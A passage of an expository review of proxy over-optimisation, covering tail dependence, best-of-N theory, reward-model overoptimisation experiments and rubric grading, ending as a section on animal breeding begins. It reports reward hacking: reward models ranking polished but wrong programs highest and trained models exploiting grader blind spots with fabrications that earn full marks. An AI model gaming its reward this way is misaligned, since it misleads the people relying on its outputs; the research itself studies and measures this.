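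Several years earlier, Malevergne and Sornette, in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, had described this weakness in market data, where a copula could fit most of the data well and still be far wrong about the extremes. They tested pairs drawn from 6 currencies, 6 metals and 22 large American stocks. They could not reject the Gaussian copula for most pairs of currencies and stocks, though it fitted the metals poorly. But they could not reject a Student t copula with enough degrees of freedom either. For highly correlated assets, they calculated that the Gaussian copula could miss a tail dependence as large as 0.6, or three out of every five extreme events that happen together.

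Measuring the correlation only among extreme options doesn't solve the problem. In *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, Malevergne and Sornette show that this correlation can vanish or persist in the limit, with or without tail dependence. It also depends on which extremes are included. For normal variables with a positive correlation, it falls toward zero among options with very high values of one variable. If the sample also includes options with very low values of that variable, it rises toward one, because most of the variation is then between two distant groups. They conclude that no single number captures dependence among extremes.

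### The curve that determines the average

The calibration curve Q(u), which gives the expected value of the true goal at each quantile u of the proxy, is enough to determine the average outcome of selection. If the true goal is Y alone, the curve is flat in the Student t example with zero correlation, rises in the examples with a correlation of 0.5, and falls in those with −0.5, regardless of tail dependence.

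Gui and colleagues derive the formula for the best of N draws from the draws' quantiles on the proxy. A draw at quantile u wins only if the other N − 1 draws all rank below it, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N draws could win, so the expected goal of the winner is N times the average of the product of the goal and u^(N−1). Since quantiles are uniformly distributed, this is the integral V(N) given earlier, in which Q(u) has the weight N u^(N−1).

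Q depends on the proxy only through how it ranks the options, so a heavy-tailed error does damage by changing which options rank highest. The size of the winning score has no separate effect. The scale of the goal does matter, because Q is an average of the goal's values.

A similar argument gives the value of one more draw. The new draw changes the result only if it outranks the current winner, and the expected goal then changes by however much Q rises or falls between the two quantiles. The current winner is below a given level u with probability u^N, and the new draw is above it with probability 1 − u. Adding up the changes in Q, each weighted by the chance of crossing it, gives

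V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

Because the weights are never negative, one more draw can reduce the expected goal, V, only if Q falls somewhere. Gui and colleagues prove the stronger result that V cannot have more turning points than Q, though it can have fewer because averaging over the curve can smooth out a dip.

If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V also has at most one peak, because the falling part of the curve gains weight relative to the rising part as N grows. Once an extra draw stops helping, no later draw will help, so it is safe to stop there. This rule can fail if Q has several peaks, which can happen when the data mix easy and hard tasks.

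For example, suppose the true goal equals an option's rank on the proxy, scaled from 0 to 1, except that the goal is zero for the top 1 percent of options. The average goal across all options is 0.49 instead of 0.5, and the correlation between the rank and the goal is still 0.94. The proxy would look excellent on almost any routine test.

| Number of draws | Expected goal without the defect | Expected goal with the defect |
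|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | Below 0.001 |

Selection works best with 9 or 10 draws. With 64 draws, nearly all its benefit is gone, and with 100 the selected option is worse on average than one picked at random. This decline can't be predicted from the correlation.

The defect does little harm at first because most small samples contain no option from the top 1 percent. In general, if two calibration curves differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, the results of best-of-N differ by at most

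(range of the goal) × [1 − (1 − δ)^N],

which is never more than the range times Nδ. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of the N draws comes from the top fraction δ, and if none does, the two curves give the same winner. Gui and colleagues call this the invisible-tail lemma. Roughly speaking, N draws test the curve down to its top 1/N and no further.

No test with a limited number of draws can prove that more draws would be safe, because for any curve that looks good up to some number of draws, one can construct another that nearly matches it up to that point and later loses all the gains. Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of draws tested.

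Assumptions about the error can help predict where a turn will come. Gui and colleagues consider a goal that an option meets or fails with equal probability, with a Student t error added to the score. The best number of draws is 5 if the error has 1 degree of freedom, 11 if it has 3, and between 22 and 24 if it has 5. Tripling the size of the error barely changes these numbers but reduces the benefit from selection. The turn's location thus depends largely on how quickly extreme errors become rare, and the typical size of the errors mostly determines how much people gain before it.

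The curve has to measure what people want, which may not be the average of Y. With a Student t copula that has 4 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, the average of Y rises throughout. But if people mainly want to avoid the ruinous options in the bottom 0.1 percent of Y, the relevant curve is the share of options that are not ruinous. That share falls from 99.9 percent across the whole pool to about 87 percent at the very top of the stated score.

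## When a proxy's errors are largest among bad outcomes

If a proxy's error is independent of the goal, selecting for high proxy scores cannot lower the goal's average value, even when the error is heavy-tailed. It can if the errors vary more among bad options than among good ones. Strong selection can then pick the worst options available, even if every error is normally distributed.

Suppose half of all schools teach for understanding and have curious pupils, while the other half drill for exams and have bored ones. Exam results average 1 at the teaching schools and 0 at the drilling schools. But drilling works very well at some schools and fails badly at others, so results have a standard deviation of 2 at the drilling schools and 1 at the teaching schools.

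| Exam result of at least | Teaching schools that reach it | Drilling schools that reach it | Share of these schools with curious pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31% | 62% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.00003% | 0.13% | 0.02% |

Mild selection on exam results favours curiosity, because teaching schools get better results on average. But a result of 6 is five standard deviations above the average for teaching schools and only three above the average for drilling schools, so nearly all schools that reach it are drilling schools.

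The difference in spread matters in practice only if it is fairly large. If results vary k times as much at drilling schools, selection loses its benefit at 1/(k − 1) standard deviations above the drilling schools' average. With k = 2, about one school in six has results that high. The share falls to one in 44 with k = 1.5, one in 3.5 million with k = 1.2, and fewer than one in 10^23 with k = 1.1.

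### When only middling options have errors

Kwa and colleagues use a case of this kind to show how hard it is to weaken the independence assumption in their optimistic theorem. Even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of the goal, the expected goal may not grow without limit. In their counterexample, the goal is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Options with a goal value between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error.

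An option with no error needs a goal value of 6 to score 6, and only about one option in a billion has a value that high. A middling option needs an error between 5 and 7, which is 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations. About one option in 800 is middling and scores at least 6, so middling options far outnumber excellent ones among the high scorers.

The expected goal then approaches 1, although Kwa and colleagues state that it approaches 0, its average. Within the middling group, the errors have the same spread at every level of the goal, so selection still favours the best of that group. The expected goal is about 0.74 among options that score at least 1 and about 0.32 among those that score at least 4. It then rises to 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and slowly approaches 1. The example still refutes the hoped-for theorem, since the goal has no upper limit and strong selection cannot raise its expected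 value past 1. The expected goal would return to 0 only if the errors had their widest spread at 0 itself.

### The goal goes where the spread is widest

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this for a bounded goal. Their Proposition 3.4 assumes that the error at each goal level r is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation σ(r) that varies continuously and is largest at a single level. As optimization pressure rises, the expected goal value approaches that level. If that level is below the goal's average, best-of-N eventually does worse than picking at random.

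The reason is visible in the logarithm of the probability density of a score s at goal level r:

−s²/(2σ(r)²) + s·r/σ(r)² + terms that do not grow with s.

At a given score, the first term depends only on the spread, and a higher goal value helps only through the second term. Doubling the score quadruples the first term but only doubles the second, so at extreme scores a wider spread outweighs any advantage in goal value. If the spread is the same for all options, only the second term distinguishes them, and the goal value goes to its maximum.

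Gui and colleagues tested this in a simulation where goal values were spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. The standard deviation of the proxy's errors was about 7.4 times as large for the worst options as for the best. They scaled the errors to produce six overall correlations between proxy and goal, from 0.5 to 0.95, and simulated 20,000 sets of 512 options for each correlation.

With a correlation of 0.5, the best number of draws was 4, and by 512 draws the expected goal had dropped by 1.939 from its peak. Since the peak cannot have been above 1.73, the expected goal must have ended below 0, its average under random choice. As the correlation rose to 0.8, the best number of draws rose to 32 and the drop shrank to 0.600. At 0.8 the proxy had a rank accuracy of 0.828, so it put about 83 percent of pairs in the right order. By the theorem, enough draws would still take the goal to its minimum,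 even though most people would trust a proxy this accurate. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, the expected goal did not decline within 512 draws, but its limit is the same.

A wide spread of errors is not harmful in itself. When the researchers reversed the pattern, so that the best options had the largest errors, all six proxies did best at 512 draws. A committee that disagrees widely about very good proposals but agrees about bad ones may therefore choose well under strong selection.

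An error proportional to the goal is a borderline case. If the goal runs from −5 to 5, the errors are equally spread out at both ends, and the second term breaks the tie in favour of the best options. If it runs from −10 to 5, the worst options have the widest spread, and strong enough optimization drives the goal to −10. How much optimization this takes depends on the size of the errors. The worst option becomes as likely as the best to exceed the threshold once the threshold reaches 20. If the error's standard deviation is 20 percent of the goal's size, that threshold is 15 standard deviations away for both options, which is too rare to observe. If it is 100 percent, the threshold is only 3 standard deviations away.

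Training with a KL penalty has a similar weakness. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the reward for an AI system's outputs into true quality and a spurious part. Training changes the weight of each quality level by a factor that depends on how the spurious part varies among outputs of that quality. If the reward is the goal plus a normal error, and the penalty is β times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies the weight of goal level g by

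exp(g/β + σ(g)²/(2β²)).

Halving β doubles the first term in the exponent and quadruples the second, so weakening the penalty increases the spread's influence faster than the goal's.

Gans also gives an example with three outputs, with qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The worst output appears only 2 percent of the time before training, but its high spurious score gives it a slightly higher reward than the best one. Weakening the penalty first raises average quality from 0.74 to about 0.86, as the middling output becomes less common. Weakening it further lowers average quality towards 0.4.

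### Large errors that come with small goals

In the main example of Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal has an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. The error has a power-law tail with exponent k and a smallest possible value η, and it tends to be larger when the goal is smaller:

P(error > x | goal = g) = exp(−g[(x/η)^k − 1]).

If η is 1 and k is 2, the chance of an error above 10 is 37 percent for an option with a goal value of 0.01 and about one in 10^43 for an option with a goal value of 1.

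The expected goal among options above a high threshold m is approximately (η/m)^k, which falls toward zero, the goal's minimum, as m grows. This is also roughly the share of options above the threshold, so the top 1 in 10,000 have an expected goal of about 0.0001. If the same errors were independent of the goal, the expected goal would return to its average of 1 as m grows. The goal and the error each have the same distribution in both cases, so the different outcomes are due only to the dependence between them.

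Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. At a threshold of 100, for example, the expected goal is one ten-thousandth if k is 2 and one hundred-millionth if k is 4. This comparison uses the same threshold for both tails, and far fewer options reach a score of 100 when the tail is lighter. If people select the same very small share of options in both cases, the expected goal is about the same, so the finding need not conflict with the usual result that heavy tails are worse.

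A lighter tail can also delay the harm until selection is extremely strong. Suppose k is 4 and η is 0.1, so the overall correlation between proxy and goal is above 0.99. About 3 options in a billion score at least 20 on the proxy, and their expected goal value is about 16, far above the average of 1. About 1 option in 8 billion scores at least 30, and the expected goal value of such options is about 0.03.

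### A goal with no floor

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the damage can be unlimited. In the example behind their Theorem 6, the goal is never positive, has an average of −1 and can be arbitrarily negative. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the expected goal among top scorers goes to minus infinity.

Only the error's tail depends on the goal. Doubling a high threshold divides the share of errors above it by 16 for the best options, but by only slightly more than 8 for extremely bad ones. To keep the average error at zero, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give half of the options at each level of the goal the same negative error.

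Terrible options are rare in the pool, which limits their share of the top scorers at first. But every doubling of the threshold increases their advantage in reaching it, and this eventually outweighs their rarity, however rare they are. Even worse options then replace them in the same way.

The expected goal falls very slowly as the threshold t rises, and is roughly −√(ln t) when t is high. If the error's standard deviation is 1, the options that score at least a million have an expected goal of about −3.5, and fewer than one option in 10^21 scores that high. The theorem rules out any general limit on the harm, but in its own example, the harm would be small at realistic optimization pressure.

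It also shows a weakness in an obvious safety test for errors among bad options. The test would check that the proxy is unbiased and has the same error variance at every level of the goal, and this proxy would pass.

### Why joint normality is safer

Dependence between the error and the goal does not always change the outcome. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's jointly normal case, the goal still rises without limit if it varies more than the error. With a and b again as the variances of the goal and the error, and c as their covariance, the proxy is

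M = (1 + c/a)·G + noise,

where the noise is normal and independent of the goal. The goal affects the average error, but the spread of the errors is the same at every level. The proxy is therefore a rescaled, noisy measurement of the goal, and it points in the right direction if a + c, the covariance between goal and proxy, is positive.

That is why it helps if the goal varies more than the error. The size of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so c is at least −√(ab). If b is smaller than a, then √(ab) is also smaller than a, so a + c must be positive.

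If the error varies more, selection can lower the goal. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the goal falls by a quarter of a unit for each unit the proxy rises. But the proxy and the goal then have a negative correlation across all options, about −0.35, so the problem would be visible in ordinary data. In the simulation by Gui and colleagues, the correlation was positive even where the goal fell below its average.

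Dependence changes how quickly the goal improves. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that a negative covariance between goal and error raises the expected goal at a given threshold. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the expected goal rises by 0.8 for each unit of score if c is 0, and by 1 if c is −0.25. However, the negative covariance also makes high scores rarer, so the expected goal among the top 1 percent of options is about 2.3 when c is −0.25, compared with 2.4 when c is 0.

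### Which real proxies have this shape

People can disguise bad work in many ways, which is one reason to expect a proxy's errors to vary widely among bad options. A sound company's accounts usually look sound. A failing company's accounts may show the failure, hide part of it or report a large profit, depending on how honest and skilled the accountants are. Likewise, a wrong mathematical proof can be obvious nonsense or more persuasive than a correct one.

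Kwa and colleagues suspect something similar happens in AI. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, yet optimising a reward model can still make performance on the true goal worse. They think dependence between error and goal explains this. Gui and colleagues found that the wrong programs with the highest reward-model scores tended to look polished.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a different reason, which they call speculative. Suppose the proxy has no long upper tail but the goal has a long lower one. For example, a customer rating stops at five stars, but a product can do enormous harm. The largest errors then occur when the harm is enormous, because the rating cannot fall far enough to reflect it.

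A proxy's error can be huge without producing a high score. If every disaster gets one star, the rating greatly overstates how good the disasters are, but nobody who picks five-star products will choose one. The danger comes from bad options that sometimes get top scores, so people need to know how widely scores vary among bad options. If disasters get five stars as often as other products do, picking five-star products doesn't reduce the chance of choosing a disaster.

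Evaluators can narrow this spread by checking suspicious cases more closely. Sports authorities test winners for drugs, and auditors may examine accounts that look implausibly good. Such checks could make the scores of bad options vary less than those of good ones, which would reverse the prediction.

The checks must become more effective as scores rise, though. Suppose inspectors remove 90 percent of the drilling schools at every score. Among schools that score at least 4, the share with curious pupils rises from 6 to 37 percent. Among those that score at least 6, it is still only 0.2 percent, because drilling schools at that level outnumber schools with curious pupils by much more than ten to one before inspection. Inspectors who look only for obvious signs of drilling may do even worse, since they will miss the schools that hide it best.

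## What over-optimised reward models show

Reward models are convenient for studying over-optimisation because researchers can apply as much pressure as they like and measure how well the goal is met at every step. But asking people to judge thousands of optimised answers is expensive, so most experiments use a substitute for human judgement. Some treat a second, larger reward model as the true goal, and others use problems whose answers a computer can check.

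### A reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the true goal. The researchers used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

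Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and set the gold score so that the original model averages zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R closely followed these curves:

- Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes the initial gains and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes them.

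Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the score returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. If best-of-N peaks at 4 nats (about 150 draws), it has lost a third of its gain by 10 nats (about 60,000 draws) and all of it by 16 nats (about 24 million draws). Beyond that, the formula gives a gold score below the starting average.

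That last prediction is an extrapolation. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data on up to 1,000 draws and then confirmed it with 60,000, but only up to 10 nats.

The winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", show details that are lost in the averages. The best of 10 draws is "A sponge", which scores 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 is a sentence about tornadoes, which scores 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 is a definition of a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 is higher than the sponge's. Anyone who knows the riddle would prefer "A sponge", so the gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people.

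Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached better gold scores. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, while training once on 8,000 different ones did. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

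Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both while raising the gold score and while lowering it. The two methods look more alike at equal proxy scores, where reinforcement learning starts with a lower gold score but reaches a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing optimization pressure between methods, though it works well within one method. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. It had an effect like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

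Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain these curves, because with such errors the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. The researchers mainly blame answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

If they are right, retraining the proxy on the new kinds of answers should help. Under some simplifying assumptions, their formula implies that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the final gold score.

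Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feeding the language model's internal states into the reward model and updating a small part of the reward model at every training step. This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, by 5.2 to 8.0 percent over ordinary training. However, the updates used the reward model's own rankings and no new human judgements, so they could adapt it to new answers without adding any information about what people think of those answers.

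### The same curve without a separate reward model

Developers can also train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that over-optimisation still occurs. GPT-4's verdicts served as the true goal, and the trained model's win rate in those comparisons followed Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning. The formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

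But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well. The two formulas diverge beyond the peak, so a good fit to either is weak evidence about how well the goal is met under much stronger pressure.

The same paper tested a correction for answer length, which is often suspected of causing over-optimisation because both AI judges and people tend to favour longer answers. The correction changed the balance between divergence and win rate but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Length was apparently only one of the features that training could exploit.

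### How much the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues later looked for one, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and optimised with up to 8,192 draws on new questions. The highest gold score each proxy reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

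Their theory explains why growth might be so slow. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If nothing is known about the other answers, the optimiser can do no better than find the best of those 2M. When quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is then at most

σ √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. If all of them are relevant, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises this ceiling by less than 3 percent.

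For the smallest proxy trained on error-free labels, the square-root formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak scores. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the two are hard to tell apart for this proxy, though the square root fit significantly better for the two larger ones. Growth in proportion to the amount of data explained only 57 percent. The pattern also held when noise changed about a third of the labels.

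The agreement between the formula and the experiment supports the formula more than the reasoning behind it. In the theory, comparisons give no information about answers that weren't compared, but the experiment tested proxies on questions outside their training data. The theory also describes the best anyone could do with the data, so it puts an upper limit on the gain from optimisation but doesn't explain why optimising a real proxy too far makes results worse.

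### Light tails and a decline anyway

Heavy-tailed errors would explain a decline even if the error and the goal were unrelated. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha.

They first scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model. The small model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's were ambiguous because of an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Because nobody starts optimising from random strings, they also had Starling score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. Those scores looked approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side.

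Random sampling rarely finds the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for them with a method that repeatedly changes tokens to raise a score. The method was designed to find text that defeats chatbots' safeguards. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33. The chat model would write that text with a probability of about e^−1340.

That is far too rare for the kind of exploit a heavy tail permits, which needs only a small KL divergence. A model that produced the text 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved normally would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by only 0.026. The same divergence would allow choosing only from the top 1 in 630,000 of the model's ordinary answers.

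These results don't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed repeatedly, because independent errors with normal tails would not cause it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error and the goal are dependent. In their explanation, an answer that activates the wrong features in a reward model gets a high score and tends to be bad because of those same features. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack.

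More recent data strongly support dependence in at least one case. Gui and colleagues tested the same Starling model on programming problems. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random. Independent errors cannot make selection worse than random choice, so Starling's errors must have depended on whether the programs were correct.

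This doesn't settle what happened in the 2022 experiments, because either cause could make the gold score fall but stay above its starting average. If the gold score follows the fitted formulas below that average, independent errors cannot explain the fall there either.

### Sixty-five pairings

The programming problems were part of a larger study in which Gui and colleagues tested how well reward models choose among existing answers. They used PPE, a public dataset from 2024 with about 500 questions for each of five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions, and writing short Python programs. Each question has 32 answers from four language models, and a computer can check whether each answer is correct. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, which gave 65 pairings of reward model and task.

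For each pairing, the researchers compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers to a question with the average accuracy of all 32. This shows whether the top eighth of the calibration curve is above or below average. It was above average in 59 of the 65 pairings, and all six exceptions were in programming.

| Reward model | Right–wrong pairs ranked correctly | Accuracy of the top four, compared with average | Best number of draws | Accuracy lost from there to 32 draws |
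|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus clearly improved and then declined. Starling, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron were worse than random choice from the second draw on. The evidence for the other two is weaker, because their losses could be due to chance after accounting for the number of pairings tested. Nemotron did worse than random choice even though it has 340 billion parameters.

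The second column of the table explains where each curve turns. Suppose a share c of the answers to a question is correct, and the reward model ranks the correct answer first in a fraction A of the pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer. The better-scoring of two random answers is correct if both are correct, or if exactly one is and it ranks first. This has probability c² + 2c(1 − c)A, so the gain over a random answer is

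c(1 − c)(2A − 1).

The gain is positive only if A is above one half. The four models with A below one half did best with one draw, which means no selection, and the two with A above it did best with two draws.

The formula also suggests that Eurus ended below random choice. At an accuracy of 54 percent, the second draw can add about 2 points at most, and Eurus lost nearly 6 points afterwards. This calculation is approximate because c and A vary between questions. Eurus is therefore the closest example in these data of a proxy that is right slightly more often than wrong overall but tends to give its highest scores to bad options. We don't need a special theory of tails to explain the four models that rank most pairs wrongly.

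Among the wrong programs, those with the highest scores were about 13 percent longer than the rest and more likely to come with an explanation outside the code. They were also slightly more likely to run without syntax errors and to include documentation, but 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or checks of their own. These are only correlations, but they are consistent with a reward model that favours presentation over correctness.

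Even so, all six failing reward models did well on programs by some language models and badly on programs by others. When Eurus scored programs by Llama 3 8B, for example, the four it scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average, but with programs by Claude 3 Haiku, they were 12.7 points less accurate. A safe number of draws therefore depends on which model wrote the answers as well as which model scores them.

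In a second experiment with more draws, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition and 1,319 school mathematics problems, then scored them with four other reward models. As long as the reward models received the question along with the answer, no decline was large enough to rule out chance.

When the reward models received only the answer, one of them, Tulu 3, did best with 4 draws on the competition problems and had lost 6 points by 256 draws. The missing question alone did not cause this decline, because when a placeholder reading "[Question omitted]" replaced the question, Tulu 3 did best with 96 draws and showed no clear decline afterwards. Sending only the answer had also put it where the user's message normally goes, and this change of format may have caused the decline. The answers Tulu 3 scored highest were shorter than average, so a bias towards long answers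 was not the cause. They were also less likely to contain a clearly marked result.

Failures are rare in these data, but the data are a fairly weak test. The PPE answers come from 2024 language models, and the reward models are no newer. With only 32 draws, a flaw confined to the top 1 in 10,000 scores would almost never show up, and modern systems may optimise much harder than this.

The only true goal in the study is correctness. This makes the results trustworthy, because they don't depend on another reward model's scores, but a correct program can still be insecure or hard to maintain. Measuring what happens to security and maintainability requires tests separate from both the reward and the correctness check.

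### Can a test give warning?

Gui and colleagues also tested whether people could have predicted the failures. They split the questions for each pairing in half. On one half, they measured the accuracy of the top four answers and, if it was below average, chose the best limit on the number of draws. They then checked whether that limit helped on the other half, and repeated the process with the halves swapped. The chosen limit clearly helped in nine of the 130 trials. Eight of those nine were in programming.

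Three warning signs were compared by the probability that a trial where the limit helped would look riskier than one where it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Warning sign | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy among the top four answers | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Few right–wrong pairs ranked correctly | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

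The test of the top answers did no better than ordinary ranking accuracy, within the margin of error. This is less surprising given that the failing models in the table all had ranking accuracy close to or below 50 percent. Within 32 draws, none of the 65 real pairings behaved like the simulated proxy that ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly and still failed on the top answers.

However, ranking accuracy doesn't fully predict whether a reward model will fail. In the answers-only mathematics experiment, Tulu 3 ranked 58 percent of pairs correctly on the competition problems, where it failed, and 57 percent on the school problems, where it showed no clear decline. Testing the top answers also shows roughly how many draws are safe.

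Limiting the draws raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average in the six failing pairings, and by 0.9 points across all 65. A softer rule, which picks an answer at random but gives higher-ranked answers a better chance, did nearly as well, with gains of 9.2 and 0.7 points. The researchers used the first half of the questions to tune how strongly this rule favours higher-ranked answers. Both rules need answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

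### Setting caution from the scores alone

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes a method that needs no marked answers, which would make it much easier to use than one that does. It sets its level of caution for each question from the distribution of scores for that question.

Their method scales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and picks an answer at random, with a weight that depends on its score r. The weight can range from e^(r/λ), which favours high scores most strongly, to 1 + r/λ, which favours them least. With λ = 0.1, the first weight makes an answer that scores 1 about 148 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.5, while the second makes it only 1.8 times as likely.

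To choose between these extremes, the method estimates how crowded the scores are near the maximum of 1. Hsu and colleagues call the tail "heavy" when many answers score close to 1. This differs from the usual meaning, under which a bounded score cannot have a heavy tail. In their model, the share of answers within 0.1 of the maximum is 0.1^(1/κ), which is 79 percent if κ is 10 and one in 10 billion if κ is 0.1. The method becomes more cautious as κ rises.

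Hsu and colleagues tested this on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 draws. Plain best-of-N tended to improve accuracy at first and then reduce it. The cautious rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Their adaptive method also avoided it and reached higher accuracy than the cautious rule. They found a similar pattern on general requests, where another reward model served as the true goal.

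No calculation based only on a reward model's scores can detect whether the model chooses well. Swapping the labels on any set of scored answers, so that right answers become wrong and wrong ones right, leaves the scores unchanged, but a model that chose well now chooses badly. This limit is consistent with the poor result for the spread of scores in Gui and colleagues' comparison. That comparison did not test Best-of-Tails itself, because the PPE scores lack the scaling that the method needs.

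The method can still be useful, because the scores show how much selecting hard would raise the proxy score. If most answers score near the maximum, selecting cautiously gives up little of the proxy score and helps protect against a bad reward model. If high scores are rare, caution gives up much more. But the method would select hard for a question with few high scores even if those scores went to the worst answers.

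Two methods from 2025 also try to make best-of-N safer. Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed *inference-time pessimism* to keep more draws from making results worse. Best-of-Tails takes its cautious rule from this method. Hadi Khalaf and colleagues studied cases where quality rises to a single peak and then falls, and proposed HedgeTune for choosing how hard to select. Gui and colleagues built their analysis on Khalaf's treatment of best-of-N, and their softer rule replaces scores with ranks, as HedgeTune does.

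Best-of-N looks worse in the mathematics results of Hsu and colleagues than in those of Gui and colleagues, who found no clear decline when the reward models were given the questions. The two studies used different reward models, and Hsu and colleagues took up to four times as many draws. One of their reward models dates from 2023 and had only 1.4 billion parameters. Neither study shows how the best current reward models behave under much stronger selection.

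### Rubrics and ties at the top

Some developers now replace a single overall score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists rubric grading among the settings where a model can exploit a grader's blind spots, for example by concealing errors. The survey traces the problem to compression, in which a grader reduces everything people care about to a few numbers, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a convincing fabrication, can both get full marks.

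Such ties limit the effect of further draws in best-of-N. If 5 percent of answers get full marks, 100 draws will almost certainly include at least one, and more draws then change nothing. The expected quality settles at the average quality of answers with full marks. That average may be good or bad, depending on how many of those answers are fabrications, and a sample of a few hundred answers is enough to find out.

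Reinforcement learning doesn't have this protection. It can change how often the model produces each kind of full-mark answer, and the rubric gives these fabrications the same score as valid proofs. If fabrications are easier to produce, they may become more common while the average score stays the same or rises. A more detailed rubric helps only if its extra criteria separate good answers from bad ones among those that already score highest.

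## What breeding for a few traits does to the others

Animal breeding has the longest record of any field on how heavy selection for a written list of traits affects everything not on the list. Breeders have applied strong selection to farm animals for decades, while experiments on reward models apply it for hours or days. American dairy breeders have long used a written list that gives each trait a weight. The US Department of Agriculture introduced its first such list in 1971, and it included only milk and butterfat (USDA, 2025).

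### How an unselected trait moves

*Heritability*, h², is the share of a trait's variance that comes from genetic differences between animals. The *genetic correlation*, r_g, is the correlation between animals' genetic values for two traits. It can arise because one gene affects both traits, or because two genes lie so close on a chromosome that offspring usually inherit them together, as with the tomato genes for fruit size and aroma.

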